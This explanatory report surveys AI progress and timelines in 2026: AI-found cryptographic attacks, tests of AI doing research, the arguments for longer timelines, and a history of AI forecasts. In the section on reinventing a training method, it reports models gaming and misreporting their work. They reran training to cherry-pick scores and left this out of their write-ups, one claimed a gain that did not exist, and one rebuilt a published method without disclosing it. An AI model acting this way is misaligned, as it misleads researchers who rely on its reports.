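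HAWK relies on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an attack would be possible if someone could efficiently find a certain kind of hidden symmetry. Mythos Preview found a way to do this for HAWK's lattice, which earlier work had left as an open question. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer. The work still grows exponentially with the size of the key, so larger versions remain impractical to break. But HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended, which removes much of its appeal.

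Several copies of the AI worked together to read the literature, do the mathematics, run computational experiments and write a program to check the attack from start to finish. Two of them developed the central idea. One dismissed it too early, but the other found a way to make it work. The Anthropic researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on managing the project, such as how to keep track of ideas.

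This account comes from the company that sells the model, but outsiders have confirmed the main result. HAWK's designers helped verify the attack, according to The Hacker News (2026), and then withdrew the scheme, as Wetmore (2026) notes in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*.

Mythos Preview also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. In its first attempts, it reported that there was nothing to find. A researcher then sent a few short prompts telling it to look for something new and worth publishing, without suggesting how. It found the key idea three days after the last prompt and finished the attack within a few more days.

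The AES attack took longer to check than to find. Two Anthropic researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They could not test it by running it, because it requires encrypting 2¹⁰⁵ messages. The table compares it with the HAWK attack and a later attack on LEA, a cipher for small devices.

| Target | Improvement | How people can check it |
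|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | Expected work cut from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps | Run the attack |
| AES, 7 of 10 rounds | 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack | Work through the argument |
| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | Encrypted messages needed cut from 2⁹⁸ pairs to fewer than 2³⁰ messages | Choose a random key and see whether the attack recovers it |

None of these attacks threatens a system in use, and Anthropic chose its strongest results to publish in full. On several other targets, including the SHA-1 hash function, Mythos Preview improved existing attacks less than tenfold. A broader test suggests that the success against HAWK was not just luck. The Hacker News reports that five models broke 65–86% of the easier schemes and between six and 12 of the full-strength schemes in CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 tasks that Anthropic developed with several universities.

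### Altman's "novel insights" and Amodei's compressed century

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". This came true in mathematics and cryptanalysis. The solution to the unit distance problem and the symmetry in HAWK were both new, and specialists in each field had looked for such results without success.

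Altman did not say what would count as a novel insight, and on a loose reading his prediction had already come true when he made it. In May 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse presented Robin, a system of AI agents that had identified ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, as a possible treatment for a common cause of blindness. In experiments run by people, the drug helped retinal cells in a dish clear away debris. A stricter reading would require AI to produce new explanations regularly in the experimental sciences, and there is too little evidence to call the prediction correct in that sense.

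Amodei made a much larger prediction in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He wrote that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. That period begins only once "powerful AI" exists, meaning AI more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Amodei thought this could happen as early as 2026. Even if it happened that year, the deadline for his prediction would fall between 2031 and 2036.

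Nobody can score Amodei's forecast yet, but the drug rentosertib illustrates why it requires faster trials as well as faster discovery. Finding the drug took about 18 months, and getting results from a small trial took roughly another four years. If AI had found the molecule instantly, the whole process would have been only 5.5 / 4 ≈ 1.4 times as fast. Amodei anticipated this objection, arguing that trials are slow largely because most drugs have weak or ambiguous effects, so AI that designs much better drugs would also shorten the trials. He also expected much of the gain to come from new research tools, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and thought AI could increase the rate of these discoveries at least tenfold. People could check that rate within a few years of powerful AI arriving, well before the predicted cures.

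### Reinventing a training method

Altman's prediction required only a few successes, but a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would have to complete whole projects reliably, including the parts that no computer can grade. In 2026, three groups tested how well AI could do this kind of work.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), trains a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had to beat a strong existing method using 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips, without internet access.

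GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but it made training much slower, and some of the apparent gain came from steps the task's rules didn't allow. After correcting for both, the researchers put the figure at 15%, and they think even this came from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, despite the model's claim that it did.

Both models had repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best results, which makes a useless method look better. If the scores of identical runs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the true score without any improvement in the method. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out. Someone who relied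 on the write-ups would have overestimated both models, so a company that used them for research would need people to check everything.

The test could also underestimate AI. SDPO worked well enough to publish, and many capable human researchers would presumably fail to match it in one attempt on the same budget. On the other hand, the models knew which score they had to raise, which removes one of the hardest parts of research. The test also covers only one task.

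Newer models did better, but mostly by recalling the existing answer. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without disclosing it. Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO but stopped after several bad results. Even when given the paper's text, Fable 5 could not match the original score. Part of AI's difficulty is therefore in carrying out ideas, so better ideas alone would not solve it.

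### Answering unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents more freedom in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked them to write their own papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control those personas. The other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was trained on. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

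The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of AI use, separate credits for experiments and full access to the web. They handled all the engineering, reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6. Before the experiments, 12 of the study's coauthors had given a median 30% chance of a "weak accept" or better. They had also given a 60% chance that the agents would find something of interest to the original authors, and both agents found a few minor things.

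The agents' starting ideas were good and resembled the original authors' ideas. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, abandoned them too soon and settled for weaker ones. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent, although their own reviews still recommended rejection.

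Those reviews could matter more for forecasts than the rejections do. An AI reviewer never accepted a paper across 15 rounds of revision, and AI reviews raised many of the same faults as the human experts. If AI can reliably recognise good research, companies could use its judgments as a reward in training, much as they use proof checkers in mathematics. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the experiment can't show that AI has this ability. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

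Some features of the study could make AI look worse than it is:

- The graders had spent months on their own answers and knew that AI had written the papers.
- There were only two questions, and newer models than Opus 4.8 were already available. However, an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when it tried one of the questions.
- Peer review is noisy. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try.

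Noise probably doesn't explain scores this low, especially since both graders criticised the reasoning and the choice of experiments. The agents also had some help from people, who supplied the research questions, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a rewrite when the first drafts were impossible to follow.

AI-written papers have passed peer review elsewhere. For example, one of three that the company Sakana AI submitted to a 2025 workshop scored above the acceptance threshold. But AI can produce papers cheaply, so a developer can submit many and report only the successes. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, at least one of ten will be accepted about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

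### Judging work that has no score

METR's November 2026 update reported fast growth in time horizons and also included tasks that test judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers graded the designs and considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. In September, METR (2026) had also used a set of rated conceptual arguments as one of five tasks for testing Claude Opus 5.5 before its release.

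Each task has its own bias. METR's staff design evaluations for a living, so they may reject ideas that would satisfy most researchers, and they would probably reject many human proposals too. Proposals are also easier to produce than working evaluations, and some that look good would fail in use. In the philosophical task, if answers are marked against human raters' judgments, a model with better judgment would lose marks for disagreeing with the raters. A model could also gain marks by learning the raters' habits without understanding the arguments.

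Results on ordinary research work are more favourable. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on jobs that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average. That figure includes credit for partly finished work, so it does not mean that AI could do 65% of the jobs. For example, a research plan can meet most of its requirements and still be useless if its main experiment would not answer the question.

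AI's judgment seems to be improving. METR rated the evaluations that Opus 5.5 designed as "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier the best models were "clearly below" it. An evaluation can presumably meet that standard and still not be one that METR's staff would want to use. Two verbal grades a year apart are not enough to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz, who worked on the update by Kinniment and colleagues, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

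## The case for longer timelines

Most researchers who expect longer timelines accept that AI proves famous theorems and writes most of the code at the companies that build it. They doubt that these abilities will soon lead to AI that is better than people at everything else. Their reasons concern how AI learns, how many chips research needs and how slowly organisations change.

### Work without quick feedback

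If AI improves fastest on tasks that a computer can grade, as it has in mathematics, its scores on those tasks could rise quickly while its other abilities improve slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, and point to agents whose research papers were rejected by expert reviewers. In May 2026, Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the techniques behind Claude Mythos probably work best in coding and mathematics. He guessed that the model would complete fewer than 20% of the jobs in the Remote Labor Index, a test based on online work.

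A few weak spots can hold back an AI that is excellent at everything else. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three researchers for the most likely technical reason superintelligence might still not exist in 2036. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, described a cycle in which each new model amazes people, then starts to seem dumb after about a month because its weaknesses limit what they can do with it.

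Suppose a research project has ten stages, and AI succeeds 99% of the time at nine of them but only 20% of the time at the tenth, choosing what to test. It would complete 0.99⁹ × 0.2 ≈ 18% of projects. Perfecting the nine strong stages would raise this only to 20%, but raising the weak stage to 60% would raise it to about 55%.

In his November 2026 replies to critics, Patel conceded much of this, saying that current AI is worse than humans at almost everything and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. However, he thinks AI can automate AI research without being good at everything, because researchers have checkable measures of general progress, such as how well a model predicts unseen text, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained on nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity.

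Patel adds that better learning methods help with many tasks at once. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images too. He therefore expects AI that is mainly good at AI research to make as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6.

Patel's argument is a good answer to people who think AI must master open-ended work before it can speed up its own development. GPT-6 still has large gaps, but it does almost everything better than GPT-3. The argument is a weaker answer to Cindy Wu, the critic Patel was addressing, who argued that most of the work is defining a measure that a model can't game. Epoch AI had already asked Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method, but the model repeated training runs and kept the best scores. Some of Patel's measures are also expensive. The general relativity test, for example, requires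 training a new model on old texts for every method a company wants to try.

Patel's reply also leaves open how far the gains will spread. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish "narrow" ability at improving AI from "broad" ability at economically useful work. In their model, narrow ability can accelerate while broad ability lags.

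### Chips and experiments

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that if AI could do research as well as human experts at today's running costs, one developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Leading companies now employ thousands. But the AI researchers would also need chips for their experiments, and Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to runaway progress.

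How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a simple version where labour and computation matter equally at the start,

research effort = (½*L*^ρ + ½*C*^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

*L* is research labour and *C* is computation for experiments, both as multiples of today's amounts. The table keeps computation fixed and increases labour.

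| Elasticity σ | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

When the elasticity σ is zero, extra labour is useless without extra chips. Erdil made the same point to Patel in April 2025, using the example of an army with excellent leaders but only 100 soldiers. Any elasticity below 1 limits research effort, but at 0.8 effort could still grow 16-fold before the shortage of chips stopped it.

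Researchers do not know which row is right. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the elasticity in two ways. The baseline model suggested that labour can readily replace computation. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced models, the estimate fell to about zero. The disagreement is about whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but consider the evidence mixed.

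In the 2025 interview, Erdil and his co-founder Tamay Besiroglu argued that computation had driven much of the progress in algorithms. Besiroglu pointed out that algorithms started improving faster when AI companies began using much more computation, and that most new methods came from companies with many chips. Patel replied that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with far fewer chips, and that better algorithms reduce the computation each experiment needs.

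Patel also cited an informal survey by Kokotajlo, who asked AI researchers how much they would achieve with one-thirtieth of their computation. They said about a third as much as usual. An AI that thinks 30 times as fast as a person, with the same chips, has one-thirtieth of the computation for each hour of thought, so it would make 30 × 1/3 = 10 times as much progress. Erdil answered that a researcher who loses chips still benefits from discoveries others make with theirs, and that nobody knows what would happen if the whole industry had one-thirtieth of its computation. His objection seems right, and it makes the tenfold figure too optimistic for the industry as a whole.

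METR's assessment of Anthropic is better evidence. Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7-fold acceleration from it, which implies that software progress sped up about 2.5-fold. If software progress is proportional to research effort, a 2.5-fold speedup is too large for an elasticity of 0.5 but consistent with 0.8. At the low end of METR's range, AI sped up software progress only about 1.4-fold, which rules out little except an elasticity near zero. Some of the gain may also have come from more chips for experiments.

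Long training runs could also slow progress. Chan and colleagues note that a run can take three months or more. At that length, a company that must finish one run before starting the next can train at most four generations of models a year, however many AI researchers it has. It might reduce the delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training run, or by finding methods that need less training.

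Tasks that only people can do could also become bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that cannot easily replace each other, so the pace of research depends on how quickly the human-only share shrinks. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects AI to become superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years. He thinks this will make experiments far easier but won't make models dramatically different in kind, and that good ideas will become more valuable than good execution. In reply, Chan and colleagues cite a model in which fast enough automation overcomes such bottlenecks, but they have no data on which tasks will remain hard.

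#### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress without more people or chips. They estimated that this would require each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents appeared, the gain had been around 9% per point. Over ten points, a 9% gain would make research about 2.4 times as productive, while a 15% gain would make it about 4.0 times as productive. They concluded that the feedback loop was not yet strong enough but was getting stronger.

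Naam (2026), in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, is more pessimistic. He estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to become five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, though he still expects AI to progress much faster than almost any other technology. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, likewise argues that self-improvement is real but does not lead to a sudden takeoff.

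All three analyses came out before METR's report on Anthropic and before Lifland and colleagues found signs that uplift per point of capability was rising, so the 9% figure may already be too low.

The loop would also change once AI did all the research. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that doubling research effort at that stage would produce 1.2 to 1.9 doublings of software efficiency, enough for progress to accelerate. If nothing else slowed it, the pace of progress would increase tenfold in about 18 months. The shortage of chips is one thing that might slow it, so the case for later dates depends heavily on that shortage.

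### Learning on the job

People are usually much more useful after six months in a job than on their first day, because they have built up knowledge of the work. METR saw this effect when it compared contractors with the maintainers of the same code. An AI that cannot build up such knowledge remains only as useful as a very capable new hire.

Patel used to make this argument. In June 2025 he wrote in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Dwarkesh Podcast) that continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience, was "a huge bottleneck". In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2025), he said that a model starts afresh with every session and so cannot improve from feedback as an employee does.

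Solving this by giving the model a longer text to read at the start of each session would take far more computation. A standard transformer compares every token with every other, so lengthening the text 500-fold, from 2 million tokens to 1 billion, would require 250,000 times as many comparisons. Agents can keep written notes instead, but notes do not capture everything a person learns from practice.

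In the November 2026 debate with Erdil, which Patel hosted, Kokotajlo predicted that limitations like this one would "melt away relatively quickly" once AI had automated AI research, and that AI would then learn flexibly from all sorts of experience. His prediction depends on AI automating research before it learns well on the job. But human researchers rely on what they learned from recent failed experiments, so AI may need the same ability before it can automate research.

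Patel now thinks AI can get that far without it, though he still says the lack of it makes current models less productive. He also answered the objection that AI will lack data to learn from. His study with Jerry Han attributed most of the improvement in public training data to better filtering and synthetic data. Patel points out that machine-learning researchers can make these improvements without expertise in any other field, so automated AI researchers could presumably make them too.

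That is a fair answer about the text that models train on before deployment, but it doesn't help much with skills that few people have ever written down. In 2025 Erdil told Patel that many human skills have no good training data, and that companies might have to deploy AI widely to collect it. Chan and colleagues similarly expect progress in fields such as biology to depend more on slow and costly real-world feedback.

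The argument for a later date does not imply a gradual arrival, because progress could be very sudden if companies do solve on-the-job learning. A person can learn only one or two jobs at a time, but copies of one model could work as accountants, programmers and researchers and pool what they learn. According to TBPN Digest, Patel thinks such a system would in effect be a superintelligence.

### Organisations and institutions

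Even a very capable AI changes little until people use it. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think it will transform society only as fast as people and organisations change. Their main example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery much more than it speeds up clinical trials.

They think such delays could change. They want researchers to ask whether computer simulation could replace some drug testing and whether regulators could work differently. In their view, people who expect superintelligence to cure almost every disease quickly ignore these questions, and people who point to slow trials tend not to ask them either.

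Besiroglu compared talk of an intelligence explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". He told Patel that engines mattered, but so did the growth of cities and changes in farming, transport, law and finance. He and Erdil still expected explosive economic growth once AI had automated enough work.

AI companies are the main exception to slow adoption, because they can use a better model in their own research almost as soon as they have trained it, without needing a regulator's approval or a change in anyone else's habits. So although slow adoption is a good reason to expect transformative AI later, it is a poor reason to expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) later. It could still delay one indirectly by reducing the revenue that pays for chips.

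### How the positions have moved

In an April 2025 interview, Erdil estimated that AI would be able to do everything a remote worker can by around 2045. Besiroglu thought it might happen about five years sooner. The title of that part of the interview was "AGI will take another 3 decades", but their dates were 15 to 20 years away.

Besiroglu explained the long wait by counting breakthroughs. By his count, AI had gained perhaps three major abilities over the previous decade (playing complex games, using language and reasoning), or about one each time training computation grew by three orders of magnitude. If AI needed three more, such as staying coherent for long periods, acting independently and fully understanding images and sound, training computation would have to grow by about nine more orders of magnitude. He thought it could grow by only three or four before spending on it took up a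 sizable share of world output.

Progress since then has been faster than this count suggests. GPT-5 was much better at reasoning than GPT-4, though it was trained with well under ten times as much computation. Erdil had also said he had never seen a reasoning model produce a mathematical concept that a mathematician would find even slightly interesting, or usefully combine ideas from two fields. Thirteen months later, OpenAI's solution to the unit distance problem did the latter.

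By November 2026, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, a change of at least five years, and more if "full automation" includes physical work. He told Patel that he mainly disagreed with Kokotajlo about what better AI researchers could achieve with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that they would produce about ten years of progress in six months at some point in the next three years. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% and thought AI was slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027.

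Patel had expected a debate and was surprised by how much the two agreed. Both thought even a 20% chance required a serious plan, although Erdil thought it was too early to pause AI development.

Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their emphasis more than their basic view. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, argued against treating AI as a separate species or a potential superintelligence. It counted electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so their 2026 essay does not contradict it by calling AI transformative. Their attention to recursive self-improvement is new. They take it seriously and plan to test it, though they expect progress to work differently from how most forecasts describe it. Neither essay depends on a date for superhuman AI, so their position is harder to score than Erdil's.

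Patel's forecast changed the most. Early in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected it by 2030 and thought AI might match the best experts in every field as early as 2027.

### Observations that would count against each view

Some tests proposed in 2025 are no longer as informative. Besiroglu said then that he would change his mind substantially if AI could download an unfamiliar game from Steam and finish it. Erdil thought AI was still very far from doing this, but he now expects it to beat any game on Steam in 2027, so success would no longer count against his view. The observations below would be more informative, provided that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

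| View | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo: AI will probably automate AI research in 2027, and progress will then accelerate greatly | At the end of 2028, people still choose most research directions at the leading companies, or AI does all the research but progress is no faster than in 2026 |
| Patel: gains in AI research will soon spread to almost everything else | AI matches the best AI researchers in 2027 but still can't learn an ordinary job such as video editing by the end of 2028 |
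| Erdil: a fixed supply of chips will probably prevent an explosion before 2029 | In 2027 or 2028, a company's models improve several times as fast as in 2026, although its computation grows no faster |
| Kapoor and colleagues: AI is falling further behind on open-ended work than on verifiable tasks | In 2027, expert reviewers accept most of the papers that agents write on new, unpublished research questions |
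| Kapoor and colleagues: organisations and institutions set the pace of AI's effects | By 2028, US productivity grows several times as fast as usual while companies and regulators work much as they did before |

The test of research papers may give the earliest answer, because Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations regularly with better models. Erdil's view will be harder for outsiders to check, because they would need a company's own figures on its progress and chip use, and Anthropic removed much of that kind of evidence from METR's last report.

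## Predictions made from 1958 to 2012

Sceptics also distrust near-term forecasts because researchers have been making them since the 1950s, and every early deadline for human-level AI passed without it being achieved. But some of the famous predictions were narrower than people now remember, and Marvin Minsky denied making the most extreme one.

### Ten years to a chess champion

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, gave a banquet speech in Pittsburgh that he had written with Allen Newell. They published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics considered to have real aesthetic value. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or statements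 about programs.

Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces Simon and Newell's reasoning. Computers could already solve "well-structured" problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known method. Most important decisions are "ill-structured", because the goal is vague or no method exists. They believed programs had begun to solve ill-structured problems too, using heuristics, which are rules of thumb that guide a search without guaranteeing an answer.

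Their main evidence was their own program, the Logic Theorist. It had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in Russell and Whitehead's textbook of mathematical logic, one more elegantly than the book did, according to *The Logic Theorist and its children*. Other programs played a fair game of checkers, designed small electric motors and composed counterpoint. Simon warned the audience that successful examples were still very few.

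IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, 40 years after the speech rather than the predicted ten. For the theorem, *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* points to the Robbins problem, a question in algebra that software solved in 1996. By a stricter standard of importance, the theorem prediction might not have come true until the unit distance result of May 2026. The prediction about music is too vague to score because it leaves open which critics had to approve. Most psychological theories still don't take the form of programs.

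In an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon 1998), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. That assessment is fair if the aim was to predict what computers would eventually do, but not if anyone was relying on the dates.

Early AI researchers also believed that whoever understood great chess would understand the core of human intelligence, according to a history that Muehlhauser (2016) quotes. But after Deep Blue's victory, Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata wrote in *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (1997) that computers were still far behind people in complex everyday environments. So knowing when a computer would beat the world chess champion would have been little help in predicting when to expect general intelligence.

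### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon's most quoted forecast is that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". He wrote it in a 1960 essay, but people often date it to his 1965 book, *The shape of automation for men and management*. The forecast was wrong whether the twenty years are counted from 1960 or 1965.

In context, the claim is less extreme. Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment, providing face-to-face services and solving unusual problems. So even if machines could do all the work, an employer might still give people the tasks where machines were least superior. Muehlhauser points out that it is unclear whether Simon was predicting anything like high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*,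 Langlois (2002) thinks that the essay's other predictions, about how people and machines would divide work in 1985, hold up remarkably well.

### Good and Minsky

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the first clear account of recursive self-improvement. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow (passage reproduced on organism.earth).

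Good's dates, which Muehlhauser collected, had much less support. In 1959 Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, which gives a range of about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 Good guessed 1978, at a cost of 10^8.7 dollars (about $500 million), give or take a factor of ten. Good argued that the hard part was matching the latent intelligence of a small lizard, and that matching a human baby's would then just cost many times more. In 1965 Good thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not by the end of the century, and by 1970 the estimate was 1994, plus or minus ten years. The ranges were all too narrow, though Good deserves credit for stating them.

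Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". If a generation is 30 years, the prediction should have come true by 1997, and it did not.

In a 1970 *Life* magazine article, the journalist Brad Darrach attributed a much bolder prediction to Minsky, quoting him as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser found good reasons to distrust the article, which calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and says a robot was nearly ready to explore the moon when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later claimed to have agreed with the AI pioneer John McCarthy that success might take from four to 400 years. But the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky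 endorsing that range is from 1981, so his expectations in 1970 are uncertain, and the quotation should not count as a failed forecast by him.

### Vinge and Legg

In a 1993 essay on the "technological singularity", the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He based this mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and added that he would be surprised if such an intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023 without a superhuman AI, though Vinge could have argued that the "means" already existed. His wider range does not end until 2030.

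In a 2011 interview, Shane Legg, who had co-founded the AI company DeepMind the year before, put the chance of human-level AI at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. At the end of 2011 he predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language and could solve simple new problems. No system clearly did all of that by the end of 2019. His forecast of a 50% chance by 2028 looks much more plausible than Good's or Minsky's forecasts did after the same number of years, since many forecasters in late 2026 give dates close to 2028.

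| Prediction | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell (1958): chess champion | 1967 | Came true in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell (1958): important new theorem | 1967 | Came true in 1996 at the earliest |
| Simon (1960): machines capable of any human work | 1980 | Missed |
| Good (1962): machine that transforms science | 1978 | Missed |
| Good (1965): ultraintelligent machine more likely than not | 2000 | Missed |
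| Minsky (1967): AI "substantially solved" | About 1997 | Missed |
| Vinge (1993): superhuman intelligence | 2005–2030 | Open |
| Legg (2011): 50% chance of human-level AI | 2028 | Open |

### Pessimists who were wrong

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked early AI in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. He argued that strong chess players see at a glance which moves deserve attention, and that programs following explicit rules could not do this. He noted that no program could yet play even decent amateur chess. Two years later he lost to Mac Hack, an MIT program. Dreyfus maintained that he had only described the programs of the time, but his explanation of their weakness implied that rule-following programs would never play at the highest level. Deep Blue later reached that level by examining 200 million positions a second and applying a great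 deal of built-in chess knowledge.

Muehlhauser nevertheless considers Dreyfus's critique largely correct and impressive in hindsight. Dreyfus often wrote that a "digital computer" could not do something when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the 1960s. He was right about those methods, but his broader wording turned out to be wrong. Language models also run on digital computers, but they learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules.

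Other pessimists were more clearly wrong. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that translation needs intuition and that computers cannot have it. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, writing alongside Simon and Munakata in 1997, admitted that he had expected Kasparov to beat Deep Blue "quite easily". The chess master David Levy did better with a pessimistic prediction that had a deadline. In 1968 he bet several AI researchers that no program would beat him within ten years, and he won.

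Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was more accurate than either camp. In 1961 he suggested that pattern recognition and translation might require a new type of computer, in which groups of components work together and no single part has an easily described job. This is a fair description of a neural network. Two years later he wrote that he did not expect spectacular results from simulated nerve cells within a decade or two. Shannon gave no date for human-level AI.

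### How common was the early optimism?

Muehlhauser reviewed this history for Open Philanthropy by reading histories of AI and tracing many predictions to their sources. He concluded that optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate it. Most early papers gave no date. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, only 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, while 42% thought it would take more than 50 years.

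The boom of the early 1980s is also weaker evidence of overconfidence than it seems. Companies were investing in expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow job such as configuring computer orders. Muehlhauser found little sign that researchers expected general intelligence to follow soon. In 1984 senior researchers were already warning colleagues that inflated expectations could cause an "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest.

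Muehlhauser guesses that if he had studied the question in the 1960s, he might have believed Simon and Minsky after less than 15 hours, but would probably have sided with Shannon after more than 40. He admits that hindsight makes this hard to judge fairly.

### Armstrong and Sotala's database

Famous quotations are a poor sample of forecasts, because people remember the most embarrassing ones. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a larger collection of 257 predictions about AI. Two researchers had gathered them from the literature since 1950 for the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with AI risk. Of these predictions, 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI.

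Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, he used the midpoint, and if they gave a year with a 50% probability, he used that year. He also accepted dates for somewhat weaker or stronger AI without adjusting them. Using single years makes the predictions comparable but loses information, since "within thirty years" could be a range or a deadline.

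The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, more than any other range. A forecaster who chooses that range can sound relevant with little risk of being proved wrong during their career.

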